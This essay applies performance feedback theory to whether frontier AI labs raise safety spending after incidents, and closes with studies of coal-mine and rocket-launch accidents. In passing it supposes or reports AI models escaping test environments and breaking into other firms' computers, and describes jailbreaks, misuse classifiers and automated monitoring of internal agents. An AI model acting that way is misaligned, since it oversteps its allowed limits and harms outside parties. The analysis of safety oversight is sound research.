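# Do AI Labs Invest in Safety Mainly After Failures? A Test of Performance Feedback Theory

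## What does performance feedback theory say firms do after a failure?

Performance feedback theory is an account of when organisations change what they do. Managers compare results with a level they regard as good enough. They look for changes when results fall short, and mostly carry on as before when results clear that level. The theory comes from research on ordinary businesses, but it also bears on the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose one of them learns that its model broke into another firm's computers during a security test. Over the next few months, the company hires security engineers, holds back a release and sets aside computing time for monitoring. The break-in may have caused these changes, or the company might have made them anyway because it was growing, a law was on its way, or its staff had long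 expected this kind of trouble. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing in some detail what the theory predicts, including where it makes opposite predictions.

### Settling for good enough

The founding text of performance feedback theory is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. They argued that a firm is a coalition of people who want different things, with profit as one aim among several. They also argued that nobody in the firm knows all its options, because finding them takes time and money. Most economists of the time instead modelled a firm as a single decision-maker that knows its options and picks the most profitable one.

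In this account, people satisfice in practice, a word Herbert Simon coined for accepting an option that meets a threshold without checking whether a better one exists. In *Structuring the situation*, a review of the research that followed, Henrich Greve (2023) explains why numeric goals suit people who decide this way. A manager with a target for each activity can ignore those whose numbers are acceptable and focus on the rest. The drawback is that managers attend only to what the numbers measure. A firm that counts injuries per million hours worked will try to keep that rate acceptable, and may overlook dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

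Cyert and March also doubted that managers ever fully reconcile a firm's goals. Firms assign each goal to a unit, which deals with its own shortfalls, and top managers address conflicts between goals one at a time as they become pressing. For example, a plant may slow its line in spring after an injury and speed it up in autumn after a quarter of bad sales, without anyone deciding how to balance speed against safety.

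Greve reports some support for the view that firms treat profitability, safety, research progress and alliances as separate goals, each with its own response, as they do in several studies. He reports much more support for the view that profit works as a "master switch", with poor profits setting off changes throughout the firm. If goals are separate, an accident should lead to a safety response regardless of profit, but if profit is the master switch, managers of a firm with healthy profits may leave the same accident to one department.

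### Where the standard comes from

The level that divides satisfactory from unsatisfactory results is the aspiration level. In everyday English an aspiration is something to strive for, but here it means the least that people will accept. A historical aspiration level comes from the firm's own past results, and a social aspiration level from the results of comparable firms. Researchers often write the historical version as a running average:

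A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

A(t) is the firm's aspiration level in the current period, and A(t−1) and P(t−1) are its aspiration level and actual result in the previous period. The weight a, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the level changes. When a is close to 1, the level barely moves, and when a is close to 0, last period's result almost entirely replaces it. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that the level is a weighted average of all past results, in which each result counts a times as much as the one that came after it.

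For example, suppose a firm has come to accept 2 serious incidents a quarter, a is 0.7, and this quarter it has 6. Fewer incidents are better, so exceeding the accepted level is a failure. The accepted level for the next quarter rises to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2, without anyone deciding to relax it. If the firm then has 3 incidents, the quarter counts as satisfactory, although 3 would have been a failure the quarter before.

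Now let the firm go on having 6 incidents every quarter:

| Quarter | Incidents | Accepted level if a = 0.7 | Accepted level if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The gap between a firm's result and its standard drives its search for remedies. If a is 0.7, a gap of 4 incidents shrinks to about 1 within a year, even though the firm is as dangerous as before. If a is 0.9, the gap is still 2.6 after a year. The standard also tightens after good results. After a quarter with no incidents, a standard of 2 falls to 1.4 if a is 0.7, so 2 incidents then count as a failure.

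Peers' results can also change the level of incidents a firm accepts. *Performance Feedback Theory*, a short summary of the field, lists three sources that Cyert and March gave for the new level: the previous level, the firm's own results and its peer group's results. If these have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example, and peers averaged 8 incidents, the new accepted level is 4.4. If peers averaged only 1, it is 3.0. A bad quarter across an industry therefore raises the number of incidents that every firm accepts.

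Much then depends on which firms count as peers. *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, by Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, pooled 99 studies and found that firms respond differently to comparisons with similar firms than to comparisons with the best in the industry, mostly when they are already ahead of the group in question. The paper also describes earlier research on self-enhancement, in which executives who feel threatened by bad results compare their firm with weaker ones, which makes the results look acceptable. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, cites evidence that middle managers' willingness to look for new initiatives depends more on how their colleagues are doing than on their own past performance.

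A running average of a firm's past results leaves out targets that outsiders set. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, points out that executives care about stock analysts' forecasts because a miss can lower the firm's market value and put their jobs at risk. But a forecast is a projection, not a comparable firm's actual result, so Gentry expects executives to treat it differently from an ordinary aspiration level. Keum studied the annual forecasts that managers publish, which reveal their targets directly, and found that pressure on resources and the consequences of missing a target determine how ambitious the targets are. So a firm under close outside scrutiny may well hold itself to a stricter standard than one based on its past results.

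### From shortfall to remedy

Problemistic search is the search for a remedy that starts when results fall below the aspiration level. For example, managers at a warehouse would start searching if a robot injured a worker and pushed the quarter's injury count above what they accept. According to Greve, people usually look for a different way of working rather than put more effort into the old one, and the search causes long and unpredictable delays to regular work because most organisations already have high workloads.

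Engineers look first at the sensor on that model of robot. Cyert and March called this kind of search "simple-minded". People assume that a cause lies close to its effect and that the remedy will resemble something the firm already does. If a new sensor seems unlikely to be enough, they widen the search to the night shift's training and then perhaps to the delivery quotas that keep people walking among moving machines. Managers consider these options one at a time and stop at the first one they expect to bring the count back under the accepted level, so if they settle on the sensor, they never examine the quotas.

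The firm therefore stops searching once it expects a remedy to work, before anyone has seen whether it does. If the remedy disappoints, the firm may search again, more widely. The search can also end without a remedy. When people find nothing, according to *Performance Feedback Theory*, the firm considers lowering its future aspiration, which falls anyway after poor results because it is based on a running average of past performance. To an outsider, a firm that has solved its problem can look much like one that has got used to it, since both have stopped searching.

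The evidence is mixed on how close to the problem firms search for solutions. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, studied pharmaceutical firms worldwide and found that those falling short on a primary goal became more likely to search in distant areas, including technologically distant ones. According to a summary of *Different Aspirations, Different Directions*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, firms that fall behind their peers search more broadly, while firms that fall behind their own past performance search more deeply. Both findings are consistent with firms looking close to the problem first, but they make "firms fix the nearest thing" too simple a summary of the whole response.

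Researchers rarely watch anyone search. In a 2018 review quoted in *Manipulating Attention predicts Problem Solving Strategies*, Posen and colleagues complain that the literature has "been black-boxing the search process". Researchers typically observe a shortfall in one year and a change in spending or strategy in a later one, and infer that a search took place in between.

*Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) draws on gambling research to argue that managers who only just miss a target take more risk than so small a gap would warrant, because they become frustrated and dwell on how easily they could have hit it. This challenges researchers' general assumption that a larger shortfall brings a proportionately larger response.

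### Searching with money to spare

Firms also experiment when nothing has gone wrong. Cyert and March call resources beyond what current operations need "slack", such as cash, idle equipment, staff time or room in the schedule. Slack search is the experimentation that happens because firms have these resources. Managers with plenty to spend scrutinize a project's expected returns less, so they approve ideas they would reject in a tight year.

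Many firms also have research departments with an annual budget, which keep working in good years and bad. *Performance Feedback Theory* calls this third kind of search "institutionalised". Anyone measuring how much new spending a failure caused has to subtract what the department would have received anyway.

Unabsorbed slack is cash or unused credit that managers can redirect within days. Absorbed slack is tied up in operations, such as surplus staff or equipment, and freeing it takes a reorganisation. *Problematic search, slack search, and institutional logic in corporate R&D strategy*, a study of Taiwanese electronics firms, predicts that unabsorbed slack raises research spending and absorbed slack lowers it. It also suggests that earlier studies got conflicting results because firms hold different types of slack.

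Spare cash also affects how firms respond to failure. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) studied two opposite ways firms respond to poor performance: buying other businesses, which uses up resources, and selling parts of their own, which frees them. Firms with more spare cash were more likely to buy and less likely to sell. The same shortfall may therefore lead to new spending at a rich firm and cuts at a poor one, and both would count as responses.

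The theory is hard to test because successful firms also tend to have slack. A profitable firm has no shortfall, so problemistic search should be low, but it also has cash, so slack search should be high. A study that tested only whether profitable firms spend more on research would combine these opposing effects, and could find no relationship even if both were present.

### A test in the Japanese shipyards

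Greve found a way to separate them. He had first studied radio stations. According to a profile by INSEAD (2020), the business school where he works, he turned to shipbuilding to see whether his findings would hold in larger and older organisations. With a grant from 1997 to 1998, he collected data on Japanese shipbuilders' production facilities, innovations, output and investment since the war.

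In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) argues that firms first decide how much to spend on R&D, then whether to launch the resulting innovations. Poor results should increase R&D spending through problemistic search, and slack should increase it too. Poor results should also make managers more willing to risk a launch. The data supported all three predictions. High performance lowered both R&D intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) and the number of innovations launched. High slack raised R&D intensity, even though slack and high performance usually occur together.

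If R&D intensity is research spending divided by sales, a collapse in orders raises it even when the firm spends no more on research. The result on launches does not have this weakness, since a firm either launches a product or does not. Separating the decision to fund research from the decision to launch is also useful, because a company can pay for research on a safeguard and never install it.

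A companion paper, Greve's *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (2003), applies the same reasoning to the growth of production assets. This investment requires a search for options and a willingness to take risks. Greve argues that either a performance shortfall or slack can start the search, and that a shortfall also makes managers more willing to take the risk.

### When failure threatens survival

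In the theory described so far, poor results prompt change. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed something close to the opposite, called threat rigidity. People who feel seriously threatened suffer stress and anxiety, take in less information and fall back on what they know. An organisation in danger of collapse would then narrow its attention and repeat its routines, even if they had served it badly.

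March and Zur Shapira tried to reconcile the two ideas in papers from 1987 and 1992. They argued that managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and a lower reference point, the survival point, at which the firm fails. Managers focused on the aspiration level take more risk as performance falls further below it, while those focused on the survival point take less because the same decline brings the firm closer to failure. *Signposts for problemistic search* (Zeijen, 2025) describes both points as subjective, so a management team can feel close to failure even when the firm's accounts indicate otherwise.

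This allows the theory to explain both boldness and caution, but it can't predict which will follow a failure unless someone specifies in advance which point managers are watching. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) proposes that managers watch whichever point is nearer to current results. The firm's resources determine how low the survival point lies, since a large firm can survive years of losses that would put a small one out of business. A shortfall should therefore make large firms bolder and small firms more cautious.

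Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies of risk-taking by firms below the aspiration level. Four pointed towards more risk and two towards less, and both of those two contradicted their researchers' predictions. Audia and Greve's own test returned to shipbuilding, with eleven builders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995 and complete records for 178 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). The risky decision was factory expansion, which they measured through changes in machinery, other fixed assets and workforce, and through the functions that a yard added or dropped. Expansion is risky in this industry because demand for ships swings widely, nobody else wants the specialised equipment, and the firms guaranteed lifetime employment.

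Among small firms, a worsening shortfall led to less expansion, as the rule predicts. Among large firms, it led to either more expansion or no change, depending on the measure. Audia and Greve take this as broad support and add that large firms seem more inert in general. The result for small firms is firmer, but eleven companies in one country are a weak basis for a general law. "Small" is also relative, since their example of a small builder had 589 employees.

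The result does not apply simply to safety either. Risk-taking in these studies means a bold commercial move, whereas a safety measure is a change that lowers risk. Threat rigidity could make such a change more or less likely. Frightened managers might keep existing procedures and refuse a costly new safeguard, or they might cancel a risky project that had long worried the safety staff.

### How strong is the effect?

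Greve counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to performance against an aspiration level. The largest meta-analysis of these studies cited here, *Unfinished business* (2023), combines 516 effect sizes from 205 studies, covering about 3.4 million firm-years. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and the firm's response is −0.076. The negative sign matches the theory's prediction that firms change, search or take risks more as performance worsens. But the correlation is tiny and accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in responses (the correlation squared), so how far a particular firm has fallen short predicts very little about what it will do next.

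Missing studies are unlikely to explain the effect. It would take an estimated million-plus unpublished studies with null results to cancel it, and a second check, which simulates the studies that publication bias might have hidden, finds none missing. With millions of observations, almost any pattern is statistically significant, so the size of the effect deserves more attention than its significance.

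The theory predicts that firms performing above their aspiration level grow complacent and change less, as Greve's shipbuilders did. Across all the studies, however, there is no significant effect. *Unfinished business* sorted the studies by the sign of their results and found an average of 0.087 for those in which successful firms changed more and −0.077 for those in which they changed less. Sorting by sign is bound to produce two opposite averages, so these figures mainly show how much the studies disagree. Slack may be part of the reason, since it encourages successful firms to experiment more, but the averages alone cannot confirm that.

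A firm's response to a shortfall depends at least as much on the setting as on the shortfall itself. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) pooled 263 effect sizes from 156 studies. The average effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on factors such as the kind of aspiration level, the measure of performance, the industry and the firm's age and ownership. In some settings, the expected relationship disappears or reverses. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), which reviews 113 studies, also starts from the observation that results vary and often conflict. The two reviews draw on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had covered separate studies.

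Differences among executives may explain some of the variation. In *Unfinished business*, studies that included a chief executive's time in the job or career experience found a weaker response to poor results (−0.059, against −0.110 in the other studies). Studies that included education or specialist background found a stronger one (−0.166 against −0.078). The paper's explanation is that long experience in the job breeds overconfidence, while specialist knowledge gives executives more remedies to choose from. This test is indirect because it compares studies that included a variable with studies that left it out, not experienced executives with new ones.

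Nearly all of this evidence concerns financial performance, usually measured by return on assets, a firm's profit relative to what it owns. The responses studied are usually research spending, new products, investment and changes of strategy. Greve cites studies in which accidents led to improved safety, but there are few of these compared with studies of profit. Firms also report return on assets on a fixed schedule, and investors can compare it across firms. Serious incidents are rare, companies define them differently, and the company that has one often decides whether to disclose it.

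## What would the pattern look like at an AI lab, and can it be measured?

A test of the theory on safety at a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable AI models) replaces profit with the lab's record of incidents as the result, and research spending with safety investment as the response. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, in public use or in testing. Safety investment is the money, computing power ("compute") and staff time that the lab uses, and the delay or lost capability it accepts, to reduce harm. A new safety policy barely counts if the lab changes nothing else, because the lab has given up almost nothing.

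### Four predictions

A lab misses a safety goal when it has more incidents than it considers acceptable. Its managers then look for a remedy, and remedies usually require investment, so safety investment should rise after incidents. This is the failure prediction. The search should subside later, but spending can stay high. For example, a monitoring system installed after a break-in uses compute every day it runs. A lasting rise in spending therefore doesn't refute the theory, but if new safety projects kept starting through quarters with few incidents, that would be harder to explain with the theory.

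The pattern would depend largely on what the lab treats as a failure. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some managers will see it as a warning and others as proof that their safeguards work. The theory predicts a response only from those who see it as a warning.

The slack prediction is that safety investment rises with spare resources, even when nothing has gone wrong. Much safety research has no obvious return, so it should benefit when spare resources let managers be less strict. But a lab's slack is hard to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's registration to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has enormous slack if judged by its cash alone, but it has promised to spend about six times that amount.

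The pressure prediction is that a lab invests less in safety when rivals press it. Cyert and March had no rule about rivals and safety, so this prediction is inferred from two other parts of their account. Firms deal with conflicting goals one at a time, so a lab that trails on a commercial goal should attend to that goal first and safety later. Rivalry also uses up slack, since the lab must spend more on chips and salaries and has less time to spare. Either step can fail. A lab that sells to banks may decide that a safer model is the way to catch up, and a lab with $131 billion can lose ground for some time before it runs short of money. If safety investment held steady under pressure, that would count against these two steps more than against the theory itself.

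The local-search prediction is that labs will invest in remedies close to the last failure. Suppose a model gets out of a test environment and breaks into another firm's computers. A close remedy is to cut the test environment off from the internet. A more distant one is to ask whether the model's training rewards recklessness, or whether to train models for hacking at all. Almost any remedy can look close in hindsight, so a fair test has to define closeness in advance, for example as a change to the same system that guards against the same kind of harm. Studies of ordinary firms give this prediction only mixed support.

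### Other reasons to spend more

A lab may invest in safeguards because its staff expect trouble. The best evidence of such foresight is a commitment that predates the incident and concerns a harm that has not yet happened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a possible example. On 19 February 2026, before that summer's break-ins, the company set a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

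Anthropic set the goal in February, so the summer's incidents can't have caused it. The incidents could have caused the early finish by drawing more people to the work, although the system may have been easier to build than expected. Earlier failures may also have contributed to the goal, because every jailbreak that a bounty hunter finds is a small failure.

Outside pressure from legislators, customers or the press could also lead a lab to invest in safety after an incident. Researchers can test this by comparing when the lab learned of the incident with when it became public. Performance feedback theory predicts that the lab starts looking for a remedy as soon as it learns of the incident. If outside pressure is the cause, the lab does little until the news breaks or a legal deadline approaches. The two explanations also differ over labs that had no incident. Under outside pressure, these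 labs should tighten their safeguards, because public alarm and new laws affect them too. Performance feedback theory predicts that they relax, because a rival's poor performance makes their own record look better by comparison.

Growth alone can also raise safety spending. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold growth in a year is about 41% every three months. If a lab's budget grew at that rate and safety always received the same fraction, safety spending would also rise about 41% each quarter, whether or not an incident had occurred. To show that an incident mattered, a researcher would need to find that safety's share of the budget rose or that safety spending broke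 from its earlier trend.

The last rival explanation is that labs announce more after a failure without doing more. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown days after reportedly filing confidentially for a share sale that would value it at close to $1 trillion, and outside observers have linked the company's safety advocacy to managing that valuation. The timing is suggestive at most, since a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. Data on spending, staffing and release dates would settle the matter. If the announcements are empty, labs will issue more statements after an incident but leave all three unchanged.

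Announcements can also be only partly true. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025 and later disclosed the gap in its own risk report. The filters did exist, but anyone counting announcements would have wrongly assumed that they covered this traffic, so a safeguard needs checking both at launch and months later.

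These explanations are compatible. A lab might plan a safeguard out of foresight, leave it unfunded for a year, and then pay for it within a week of an incident because it has cash and a journalist is asking questions.

### What could an outsider count?

Spending is the most natural measure. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs but not to list safety separately, and often no clean separation exists. For example, an engineer who stops a model from obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page makes it both safer and easier to sell.

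Spending is also a poor measure of how much research a lab gets for its money. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Teams were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Teams of AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, which is too little to stand out in any company's accounts. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

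An advantage of measuring compute is that outsiders could in principle check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But a lab can improve its safeguards while using less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Anthropic's model Claude briefly assesses each conversation for misuse straight after replying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic runs it in addition to its other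 checks, so total compute rose slightly. But a lab that replaced a compute-heavy classifier with a similar check would show a fall in safety compute with no obvious loss of safety.

Staff counts have a similar problem. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that its best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower, but a safety team could clearly do more work without adding staff. Some safety work hardly involves people at all. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of Anthropic's internal AI agents each week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. A company can also increase its safety headcount by renaming another team.

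Delaying a model costs a lab money, so delay is hard to fake. But it is also hard to tell when a model would otherwise have come out, because labs seldom commit publicly to a date. Labs also postpone models because of bugs or a shortage of chips, and they may cite safety instead because it is a more flattering reason.

Paused work comes closest to forgone capability, but a company that pauses may give up less than it appears to. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. In their hypothetical example, research that improves capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during a slowdown, when serving customers takes 51%. The company does much less research but has more compute for earning money, so an outsider who counted the whole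 reduction in research as a sacrifice would overstate what the company gave up.

Publications are the easiest sign of safety investment to count, but probably the least reliable. They appear months after the work, they also serve as advertising, and a lab may have good reason not to disclose exactly how its safeguards work. A rise in papers after an incident could reflect a decision to publish work the lab had already done.

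### Level and share

Safety spending equals the total budget multiplied by safety's share of it, so spending can rise while the share falls. Suppose a lab spends 6 units of a 100-unit budget on safety, and a year later spends 12 units of a 400-unit budget. The lab can truthfully say it doubled its safety spending, even though a critic would be right that safety's share halved from 6% to 3%.

The level of safety spending matters more for how much research gets done, while its share of total spending is a better guide to the lab's priorities. Neither measures protection directly. If a lab doubles its safety spending but runs four times as many AI agents as last year, it may monitor each agent less closely. The distinction between level and share also matters for promises. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then was for a fixed amount, which became a smaller share of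 the company's total compute as that total grew.

The distinction also affects the slack prediction, which is hard to tell apart from plain growth because richer labs spend more on safety under both. Growth alone leaves safety's share of spending unchanged, while slack search should raise it if safety research is among the uncertain projects that managers turn down in a tight year. If spare money goes to speculative capabilities research instead, the share could fall.

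### One week in July

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. The post offered measurements that other labs could copy, including the share of compute used for safety research. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, this was about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

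Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, adds that safety made up 12% of the research that AI led. Perhaps safety teams hand more of their work to Claude. Or perhaps people still direct the largest training runs, which would raise capabilities' share of the total and make the AI-led research look more focused on safety by comparison.

The estimate relies on a classifier that sorts computing work into categories. To check it, according to Park, an outsider would need definitions of the categories, published together with the numbers, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of the work. Both matter because a lot of research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, a better method for getting a model to follow instructions makes the model less likely to do harm and more useful to customers. A company that counted such work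 as safety would report a higher safety share for the same research. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a capabilities benefit as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in that direction, partly because companies might reframe their work to keep it out of the capabilities total.

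The choice of total matters too. Anthropic's figure covers safety research as a part of research and development, so it presumably leaves out the filters that check customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen's example for normal times gives 64% of compute to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers, with the rest serving customers or standing idle. A further 2% serves customers and also feeds back into training, which is how they reach 66% for capabilities. If the "other research" is all safety work, this one imaginary company could report any of the following:

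| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and safeguard classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |

So Anthropic's 6% can't be set beside another lab's percentage until both have used the same definitions.

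Anthropic warned that the share does not represent its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, IT之家 reports. The warning is fair, since a team that mainly reads transcripts or interviews biologists may use hardly any compute. The company also expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate on slowing down.

In dollars, 6% is a substantial sum. If two-thirds of the nearly $10 billion that Josh You reports for the third quarter went to research and development, 6% of that would be about $400 million of compute for safety research. The two-thirds comes from Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, so the $400 million is only a rough estimate.

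A single week cannot show a trend, and it may not be typical, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute on safety every week and 94 on capabilities during a big run, so safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and capabilities work drops to 44 units, safety's share doubles to 12%, even though the lab still uses the same amount of compute on safety. An outsider who compared those two weeks, with an incident in between, would mistake the doubling for a response to the incident. The July estimate is a baseline that will be useful once Anthropic repeats it with the same definitions over a longer period.

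### Looking for a second figure

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. This legal form obliges it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law sets no minimum budget for pursuing that purpose.

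Mowshowitz read the filing closely and drew ten main points from it, about cash, compute, growth, control of the company and its attitude to risk. None is a figure for safety spending. This is only weak evidence that the filing, which is very long, contains no such figure, but he was looking for signs of what the company would pay for safety and would probably have noticed a budget line. He concludes that the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research, which is the kind of worry the pressure prediction concerns.

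Some of this may be because the documents are written for different readers. Investors dislike costs that bring in no revenue, so a company has reason to make safety look cheap in a prospectus, but to make it look like a priority in a post urging the whole industry to slow down. A researcher who compared a figure from each might mistake the difference in audience for a change in safety investment.

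Independent indexes do not directly measure safety investment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the 2025 editions, experts gave companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Grades make labs easier to compare, but they combine conduct, policies and disclosure, so a lab can raise its grade by publishing a document it had already written or double its safety compute without changing its grade.

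Regular disclosure would help more. Two months after Anthropic's post, Dean and Larsen were still proposing that companies start it. They suggest a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, that gives an estimated error rate and describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not counted as capabilities research. They think strong auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities research. But if they mean 6% of a company's compute, the error would be as large as the entire safety share in their example.

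Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what the public might learn from such access. METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Details of how a lab divides its compute would probably raise the same objection.

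### Few labs and several causes

Testing the theory would be difficult even if every lab published a reliable safety share each quarter. A researcher would need about 1,350 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.076, the average among ordinary firms, at the usual 5% significance level. Five labs reporting every quarter would take nearly 70 years to supply them, and longer in practice because one lab's successive quarters are not independent. Labs may well respond much more strongly to a serious break-in than firms do on average to disappointing profits, and a large effect takes far fewer observations to detect. But serious incidents are rare, and several labs may have theirs in the same few months.

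Researchers commonly address such problems by comparing the change at a firm that had an incident with the change at a similar firm that did not. AI labs are poor controls for one another because their staff read the same incident reports, many are subject to the same laws, and their budgets grow at different rates. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, while Anthropic's quadruples. If both companies spent a constant share of their compute budgets on safety, the ratio of Anthropic's safety compute spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third over a year. If Anthropic had an incident in January, a researcher using this method would wrongly attribute that rise to the incident.

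Reporting may also change after an incident. A lab under scrutiny has more reason to look for incidents, to disclose those it finds and to describe its existing work as safety work. Measured incidents and measured safety investment could then rise together even if neither had actually changed. Real responses can also be missed, because when a lab fixes a problem without disclosing it, neither the incident nor the safety work is counted.

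Individual cases can still rule out some explanations if the dates are precise enough. If a lab funded a safeguard before an incident, the safeguard was not a response to it. If managers approved the funding after they learned of a break-in but before anyone outside knew, press coverage was not the cause, though fear of future coverage might have been. Researchers need the dates of internal decisions to check this, and labs choose which of those dates to publish.

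## Do firms in other hazardous industries get safer after accidents?

Mining companies, airlines, railways and rocket makers have had accidents for decades, and many of these are in public records. The records suggest that firms often get safer after a serious accident, but that the improvement can fade within a few years.

Most of this research measures later accident rates rather than spending, so it tests the failure prediction only indirectly. A mine can become safer at almost no cost if a death frightens people into following existing rules. A railway can also spend heavily on a remedy that doesn't work, and its accident rate won't reflect the spending. A lower accident rate is decent evidence that people changed something, but it doesn't show what the firm gave up to make the change.

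### After a death in the mine

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to his university, BYU, the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. For two years after a fatal accident, a mine was about 85% less likely to have another. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before.

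The 85% reduction is probably based on a small number of accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. If these mines were average, only seven or eight of the 938 cases would be followed by another fatal accident within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have fatal accidents are probably larger and riskier than average, so the actual numbers are likely higher, but the exact percentage should still be treated with some caution.

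Minor accidents had a much weaker effect. Each one lowered the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7% for a year and then made no difference. A fatal accident also lowered the risk at any mine in the country by 2.5 to 3%. This is much smaller than the 85% reduction at the mine where the accident happened, but it applies to thousands of mines. The United States had about 39 fatal accidents a year in this period, so a 2.5% reduction lasting one year would prevent about one. An 85% reduction at a single average mine for two years would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident. If both estimates are right, learning from a fatal accident mostly benefits workers at other mines.

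Madsen could not tell from his data how the mines improved. He guesses that a death reminds miners how dangerous the work is, so they follow existing procedures more carefully. That would make mines safer with very little safety investment. The lesson may then fade simply because the people who learned it leave. Madsen points out that 37% of the industry's employees leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40% of those present at an accident would still be at the mine two years later, and about 10% after five years.

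Research on space launches has similar findings. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, compared how success and failure affected organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Failures led to more improvement than successes did, and the knowledge from failures lasted longer. Desai describes the knowledge gained from success as "often fleeting" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they allow that it may happen in other industries.

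This fits the failure prediction, but rockets are an easy test of it. A rocket that explodes is a failed product, usually with a customer's satellite on board, so its maker has to fix the problem even if it cares only about sales. The result is weaker evidence about firms whose accidents mainly hurt outsiders.

### How far do firms look for the cause?

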